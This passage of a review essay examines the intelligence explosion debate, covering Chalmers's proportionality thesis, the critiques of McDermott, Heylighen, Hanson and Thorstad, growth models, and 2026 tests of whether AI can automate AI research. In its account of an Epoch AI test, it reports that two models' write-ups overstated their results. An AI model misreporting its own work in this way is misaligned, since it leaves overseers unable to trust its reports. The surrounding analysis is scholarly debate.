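Bringsjord's scale leaves out nearly everything that people mean by intelligence. Dennett had the opposite worry, that measures of intelligence are too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such measures still track something people care about, and suggested that the argument might work just as well on a less human-centred scale, even one that humans had not devised. He also noted that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

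In 2019 Chalmers offered a working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve a very wide range of one's goals. This definition is less tied to humans and could apply as easily to an octopus or a machine as to a person. But somebody still has to choose which goals to test, and for current AI that choice greatly affects the result. A language model that outscores nearly everyone on a mathematics exam may be useless at clearing a table. Dennett's objection is a good reason to distrust any single number for how intelligent an AI is, though it doesn't refute the argument.

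Chalmers's fallback version, which replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, avoids the problem. The obvious candidate for that capacity today is skill at AI research, which Aleksander doubted machines would acquire. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

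### Can AI do AI research?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) list parts of the work of AI R&D that AI can already do: software engineering for AI research, creating datasets, and improving a system against a fixed measure of success. They write that one obvious gap is carrying a research project through from start to finish.

Owen and Bye describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose models that had never seen the paper and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated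 the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully match it.

Epoch set a severe standard by comparing the models with a single successful paper. Most human researchers trying to match a particular successful paper would presumably fail too. It would be fairer to compare the models with human experts who had the same problem and budget and didn't know the answer.

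A further test makes it harder to blame the low scores on Epoch's choice of paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished research papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each, and they did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the agents' work and rejected it both times. Two cases are very few, but here too the agents could do the engineering and fell short on the research itself.

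Aleksander was wrong that people would need a complete theory of the mind before building machines that could do any of this. He may have been closer to right about how hard it is to automate design as a whole. The models in these tests can already do large parts of an AI researcher's job, but they are worst at coming up with better methods, the part an intelligence explosion most depends on.

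## Would self-improvement level off?

Even if AI systems become better than people at designing AI, there will be no intelligence explosion if each new system improves on its maker by less than the previous one did. Drew McDermott and Francis Heylighen both argued that self-improvement would run into a limit. Robin Hanson thought self-improvement mattered less than Chalmers supposed, because ordinary growth would lead to vastly greater intelligence anyway.

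### A series of designers

Chalmers supports his amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++, with an argument about a series of systems. He calls the first AI+ "AI1" and its creator, which may be human, "AI0". The difference in intelligence between them is δ, the Greek letter delta. AI1 creates AI2, AI2 creates AI3, and so on, and each of these systems has to exceed its creator by at least δ. The argument runs:

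1. If AI+ exists, then AI1 exists.
2. If any system in the series exists, it will create the next one, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it will include AI++.
4. So if AI+ exists, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If δ is 10%, it takes 49 rounds to multiply intelligence by more than 100.

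That leaves step 2, which depends on the proportionality thesis. A system that is 10% more intelligent than its maker must be able to design something 10% more intelligent than anything its maker could design. Chalmers saw that this might fail. A 10% increase might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, which is far short of AI++.

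Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one class of systems, and only long enough to reach superintelligence. At one round of self-improvement a year, 49 rounds would also fit his timescale of decades.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He thought a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next increase larger than 10%. He also suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

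In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeated a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience had offered at a Berkeley discussion. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspected that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain also sets a limit. An AI designer may escape that limit because it can redesign the brain as well as the lessons. But Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so a defender needs another reason to think that gains carry over proportionately in AI design when they do not in teaching.

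### McDermott's limits

McDermott thought that the third premise fails and that there is little reason to believe AI++ is possible. The account below relies on Chalmers's reply, Awret's introduction and another critic's report, not on McDermott's own commentary, so it may not do his case justice.

McDermott first pointed out that a series of increases can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ. It requires every system in the series to exceed its creator by at least the same amount, so the gains cannot keep shrinking in this way.

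That is correct, but Chalmers's definition of the series doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the systems in it. If the gains shrink below δ, the series ends and step 2 is false. The dispute is then about whether gains of at least δ are possible.

How fast the gains shrink also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a process that adds one unit, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on in proportion to 1/n. The total grows without limit even though the additions keep shrinking. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level when Chalmers's percentages follow the same pattern.

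| Rounds | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Endless | No limit | 1.21 | No limit |

After two rounds, nobody could tell the shrinking series apart, although only one has a ceiling. The one without a ceiling would need about 60 billion billion rounds to reach 100 times the starting level, so in practice it would also fail unless the rounds became extremely short.

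McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he argued that breakthroughs in hardware design are unpredictable and come in jumps, so nobody can count on a smooth path from one to the next. For software, he held that artificial evolution is not extendible and that ordinary programming may not be.

Chalmers replied that extendibility matters for his second premise, the step from AI to AI+, which requires only a small improvement. After that, he expected increasingly intelligent systems to keep finding new methods rather than extend one method all the way to AI++. Computer hardware has developed in roughly this way, as engineers moved from valves to transistors to integrated circuits.

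McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, went further and claimed that no methods are extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P = NP, a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of superintelligence at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but argued that McDermott had formalised the wrong thing. His version of an extendible method must produce programs that quickly solve every solvable problem of a given size in a notoriously hard class, with the size changing from step to step. An intelligence explosion only requires programs that vastly outperform people. For example, a program can plan much better delivery routes than a human dispatcher even if it can't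 quickly find the best route in every case. Muehlhauser wrote that he had sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

Muehlhauser also reported that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary because of a miscommunication with the editors. He recommended a corrected version on McDermott's website. Some of Chalmers's criticisms may therefore concern wording that McDermott had already changed.

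Chalmers had one more reply, which would work even if intelligence leveled off. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. McDermott allowed that AI+ might exist, and hundreds of AI+ systems working at that speed would achieve even more.

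The Manhattan Project example is weaker than it looks, because the project had to build enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and thinking 160 million times faster would not make the factories run faster. Chalmers had also said in 2010 that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence. The reply is about how much fast AI could achieve, which is important but does not support the third premise.

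### Heylighen's fixed point

Heylighen made a general argument about processes that work on their own output. For example, repeatedly taking the square root, starting with 100, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, approaching 1. The square root of 1 is 1, so the process can go no further. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Heylighen expected self-improving programs to behave similarly. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and a good one makes those instructions fast. A compiler working on its own code might speed itself up by a factor of 2 on the first pass, 1.3 on the second and 1.1 on the third. It would end up roughly three times as fast as it started.

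Not every repeated operation levels off like this. Repeatedly doubling 100 gives 200, 400, 800 and so on without limit. The compiler is the better example because it improves by removing waste, and any program contains a limited amount of waste. A designer that could invent a different way of doing the job would have more room to improve. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping", because the designer sees higher ground some distance away and jumps to it instead of climbing to the top of the nearest hill.

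Intelligence must have a ceiling, and Chalmers accepted in 2010 that the laws of physics impose one. But the ceiling would stop an intelligence explosion only if it were fairly close to the human level, and Heylighen concedes that his argument does not show where it lies. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. Even McDermott, by Chalmers's account, said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

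### Growth without an explosion

Awret describes Hanson as agreeing with all three premises but basing his expectations on long-term economic trends rather than on Good's recursive argument. Hanson was not arguing for a ceiling on self-improvement, and Chalmers's arithmetic about rising IQ scores deals only with the weaker part of his case.

The stronger part of Hanson's argument is about changes in the rate of growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every 1,000 years once they farmed. In the past century the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. Each new era therefore multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 100. A similar increase would make the economy double every few months or less, and Hanson thought that if it is coming, it should start within a century or so.

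Chalmers wrote that Hanson gave no argument for such an enormous speed-up. That seems a little unfair, since Hanson extrapolated from two past transitions, although two is very few. Hanson was also measuring what a whole civilisation can do. People today can do far more together than foragers could, with much the same brains. If superintelligence means that kind of collective ability, it could arrive even if no single system were far more intelligent than a person and the proportionality thesis were false.

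### Returns on better designers

Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. But Awret read Igor Aleksander as doubting the thesis. Other writers took up the question in the following years.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted Chalmers's statement of the thesis and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. The threshold is sharp. In the first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, the average was only 1.0006, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

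Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% has a multiplier of one half, since each gain leads to another that is half as large. Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome an "intelligence fizzle". If the multiplier is only slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. If it is well above one, an AI can rapidly improve its own software and acquire more hardware, and people have little time to react.

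Yudkowsky defended that last possibility. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds do not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to build themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admitted that the evolutionary comparison is greatly oversimplified. It also doesn't cover progress beyond human intelligence, which is what the skeptics are worried about.

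In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued the opposite. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed the assumption that rapid growth would continue from there. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending far more, because research productivity fell eighteenfold.

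Bottlenecks can also slow self-improvement. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process is only ten times faster. Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

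Thorstad raised two good objections to Chalmers's Turing example. The example comes from the very early days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Without this example, Chalmers has very little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis.

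But Thorstad goes too far in saying that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His figures show that the same amount of research achieves less as a field matures. In an intelligence explosion, the amount of research would grow because better AI would do more of it, whereas discovering a drug doesn't give a company more chemists. The drug figures don't show whether the extra research would outweigh the extra difficulty.

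Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author replied to criticisms like Thorstad's in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Their mathematical model of when strong growth would occur assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to available computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. A critic might doubt that a thousand copies of one brilliant engineer are worth a thousand different engineers, since the copies would all have the same blind spots. But copies could retrain in different specialities, while a company that hires a thousand more people has to choose from an increasingly weak pool.

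In a standard economic model, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to I^λ / A^β. Here I is research effort, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

The pace of growth then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. When r is 1, each takes the same time, much like Chalmers's steady 10% gain at one round a year. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, but efficiency keeps doubling. So diminishing returns can prevent an explosion without producing a ceiling like the one in Heylighen's square roots.

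*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews attempts to estimate r. The best available data, which cover software research in general rather than frontier AI, suggest inconclusively that returns may be high enough for runaway growth. The paper also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence.

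Even a favourable r might not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers the case where some research tasks still need people. More efficient AI speeds up the other tasks, but the human tasks limit overall progress. In the long run, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth of effective computing power and the automation of the remaining human tasks. If models stay as weak at inventing new methods as they were in Epoch AI's tests, running many more copies will not start an intelligence explosion.

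### The pace of progress in 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

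AI's help may have made a difference even though the rate was steady. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research just to keep the same pace, and AI may have supplied some of that research. But Google DeepMind's capabilities were not accelerating, which they would be in an intelligence explosion.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim is compatible with the October report if AI's contribution had grown in the meantime. It is also weaker than the proportionality thesis, because AI can be a major help to its designers without helping more in each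 generation.

Data from OpenAI provide more evidence of acceleration. Developers measure a language model's "loss", which is lower when the model is better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published the record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the amount of computing and data used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

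By this measure, progress at OpenAI has not levelled off. The figures do not separate AI's contribution to the acceleration from that of human ideas or greater spending, so they cannot confirm the proportionality thesis. They also cover less than a year of faster progress at one company. As Thorstad objected to the Turing example, a short stretch of rapid growth is weak evidence about what will happen after many more rounds.
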